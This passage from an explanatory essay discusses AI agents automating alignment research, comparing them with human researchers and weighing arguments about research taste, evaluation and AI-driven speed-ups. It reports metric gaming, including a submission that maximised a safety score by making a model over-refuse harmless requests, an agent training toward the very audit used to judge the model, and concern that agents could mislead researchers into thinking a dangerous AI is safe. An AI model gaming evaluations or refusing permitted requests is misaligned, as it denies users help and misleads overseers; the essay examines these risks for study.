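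For each failure, they picked a small public model that showed it and three to five tests that measured it. Five agents, this time running Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for a way to train the failure out of the model. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and posted the result for the others. This continued for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The score combined the tests so that a method got zero unless it improved the result on every one.

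The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw. An automatic check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, though it could miss a drop of up to about 11 points.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. All had published on at least one of the ten, and they had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents found a better method for all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the abilities check and scored above zero. For the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

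Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because only the agents could test an idea, see where it failed and improve it. The agents' scores rose throughout each run. The 28 researchers may also not include the strongest in alignment, who have more time and better equipment at the leading companies.

The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods for each failure, while people submitted about four. If the agents' ideas were no better than the humans' and every score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the best method would come from the agents 97% of the time for any one failure, and about 80% of the time for all seven. The agents' methods were not independent, because each agent could build on the others' results, but the calculation shows that the agents could have had the best method for all seven failures just by submitting more methods,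 so this result does not prove that their ideas were better.

### Why directions helped once and human ideas did not

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would give the agents a better start. In 30 runs the agents began with a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The agents did about equally well in both sets of runs.

For the disguised harmful requests, the researchers also compared three kinds of team, with seven teams of each kind. The first kind had no human ideas, the second shared one human idea, and the third had a different human idea for each of its five agents. The teams without human ideas did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

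The five different ideas made the search more varied only at first. Early on, teams with five ideas used the equivalent of 3.7 equally common types of method, compared with 2.8 for teams with one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all three kinds of team were down to the equivalent of 1.3 types.

This seems to contradict the April result, where different starting directions helped a great deal. But the two comparisons differed in several respects.

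| | April: assigned directions | August: human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A vague area to explore | A complete written method |
| What unguided agents had | Older methods and general background | A detailed survey of earlier research |
| Effect on variety | Lasted | Gone within about 20 methods |
| Comparison | One team of each kind | 30 runs of each kind, and seven teams of each of three kinds |
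| Effect on the best score | Large gain | No gain |

The form of the guidance probably matters. An agent given a vague direction can still find a good idea within it, while a complete method may be a bad one. The April team's trouble with ideas written in advance fits this explanation. The April and August problems may also have differed. Several approaches worked well in April, so a team that settled early on self-training missed better ones. In August, for most failures, one type of method dominated the search, and runs with more variety did not score higher.

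Chance is a third possible explanation, especially for the April result. When Chen and colleagues repeated a run under the same conditions, the scores sometimes differed by more than the effects they were trying to measure. Running several teams with vague directions and several without, on both problems, could settle the question at fairly low cost.

The agents may still have needed human ideas, even though the 30 ideas brought no gain. Every team had read the same survey, which summarised years of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. In one trial without internet access, removing the survey lowered the best sycophancy score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this compares only two runs. An experienced researcher may have had little to add in eight hours because the agents had already read what that researcher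 knew.

### Where numbers can replace research taste

One interpretation of these experiments is that quantity matters more than individual talent wherever a computer can score the results. Anthropic suggests that the volume of agents' ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. Wen and colleagues go further and doubt whether taste, as opposed to a variety of ideas, is needed at all.

Whether many attempts by AI agents can replace a rare expert depends on what each attempt costs. Suppose one in ten of an expert's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of an agent's. The expert needs about 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and the agent needs about 300. If an attempt costs $20, the agent's attempts cost about $6,000 in total, and there is little need to find the expert. If each attempt means training a large model for $1 million, using the expert saves about $270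 million. Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to be expensive to work on, because they may appear only when a model has worked on something for days.

The agents' success also depends on the quality of the test. In a separate run, they worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. They had only one test to improve and closed 71% of the gap on it. The resulting model closed 2% of the gap on a second test of the same failure and did worse than the untrained model on a third. The agents did well in the main study partly because people had chosen several good tests and devised checks in advance.

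Another of those checks covered harmless requests. When agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a larger model, the submission with the highest safety score got more than twice as many points as the eventual winner, largely by making the model refuse more requests, including some it should have helped with. The researchers rejected the submission because they had expected this side effect, but they could not have checked for one that nobody had thought of.

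Perhaps for this reason, the authors retitled another version of their paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It proposes that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

Unlike the April experiment, the same study provides some evidence that this could work on a company's own models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agent had been working to improve the model's score on that same kind of audit, so the two versions could differ more in behaviour that the audit does not cover.

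### Which alignment research people can check

On the other reading, agents make experiments cheap, and the scarce skills become choosing problems and judging answers that no test can score. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He sorts research by how people can tell whether it is good:

- In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a clear measure, such as how often a model gives in to a disguised harmful request.
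- In normal science, they have to interpret experiments and decide what to try next, but their explanations make predictions that further experiments can test. Carlsmith puts most empirical alignment research here.
- In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His examples outside alignment are philosophy and forecasting the distant future. Within it, he includes work on the nature of agency, new threats, and overall arguments that a system is safe.

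Evaluation matters for automation because developers train agents on whatever they can evaluate. If reviewers reward persuasive essays, agents will learn to write them, whether or not the arguments are right. People have a good record of judging empirical science but a much weaker one in philosophy, where experts can disagree for centuries. Carlsmith therefore expects conceptual alignment research to be the hardest kind to automate safely. Experts already disagree about which human alignment research is good, so a company that wanted an agent to match the best conceptual researchers would first have to decide which experts' judgment to use.

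He is still fairly hopeful. His first goal is an AI that can safely do all of alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he thinks reaching it may not require major conceptual advances. Automated experimenters could also improve the tools for checking conceptual work, for instance by testing whether debates between AIs help people reach correct conclusions, or whether interpretability can reveal that a model is misleading people. If he is right, the need for a few exceptional judges may be temporary. If the first goal does require a conceptual breakthrough, the field will need people who can make it before the agents can help much.

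Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less hopeful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could lead researchers to believe that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The answers to some alignment questions are so hard to check that research on them will contain errors nobody notices. Human researchers make such errors too, but agents built from the same model are more likely to make the same errors as each other.

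Suppose a company relies on five safety tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If one model designed all five and they share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. More agents running on that model would add more tests, making the evidence for safety look stronger without making the company's AI safer. Using models from different companies, or having people design some of the tests, might reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

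### Whether this favours a few people

Agents could widen the productivity gap between the best researchers and everyone else. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If the same is true of alignment, someone with good ideas who once needed a team to test them could direct a hundred agents instead. This would help Connectors, who originate research directions and whom few organisations wanted to hire in 2024.

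Thomas Kwa points out that faster coding can raise total output only so far if the rest of the work remains a bottleneck. A researcher who spends half their time on experiments could at most double their speed, even if agents did the experiments instantly. A conceptual researcher who spends a tenth of their time on tasks an agent can do would gain at most 11%. Agents may therefore widen the gap between good and average experimenters while doing little for the people who work on the central problem.

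Agents are also getting better at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this at difficult points in real research projects. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is part of research taste, but a person had already chosen the project. Nobody has published a similar test of whether an agent can pick a research direction that turns out to matter years later.

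Even if judgment stays scarce, more than a few people may have it. Hundreds of researchers can probably design a good test for sycophancy, and the field could train more, but far fewer may be able to recognise a correct new statement of the central alignment problem. The second reading therefore supports the case for rare individuals mainly in conceptual work, where that case was already strongest.

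### How much research AI already leads

Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The figure had been under 1% in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). In August, Claude was at least an active collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it entirely by itself.

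The estimate covers about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI had done them, and a separate copy of Claude rated Claude's share of the work, so the model was in effect grading itself. The figure also describes AI development in general, so Claude could lead a quarter of a company's research without leading any conceptual alignment work.

The outside testing organisation METR has since spent 11 weeks studying whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, and interviewed about 15 of the company's employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Most of the evidence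 came from tasks with clear answers. Globaia's summary adds that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

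If all of AI development sped up by METR's central estimate, systems that would have taken ten years to build would arrive in five. Agents might let alignment researchers keep up on failures they can already measure. But a conceptual research programme that needs ten years of serial time would be only half finished by then.
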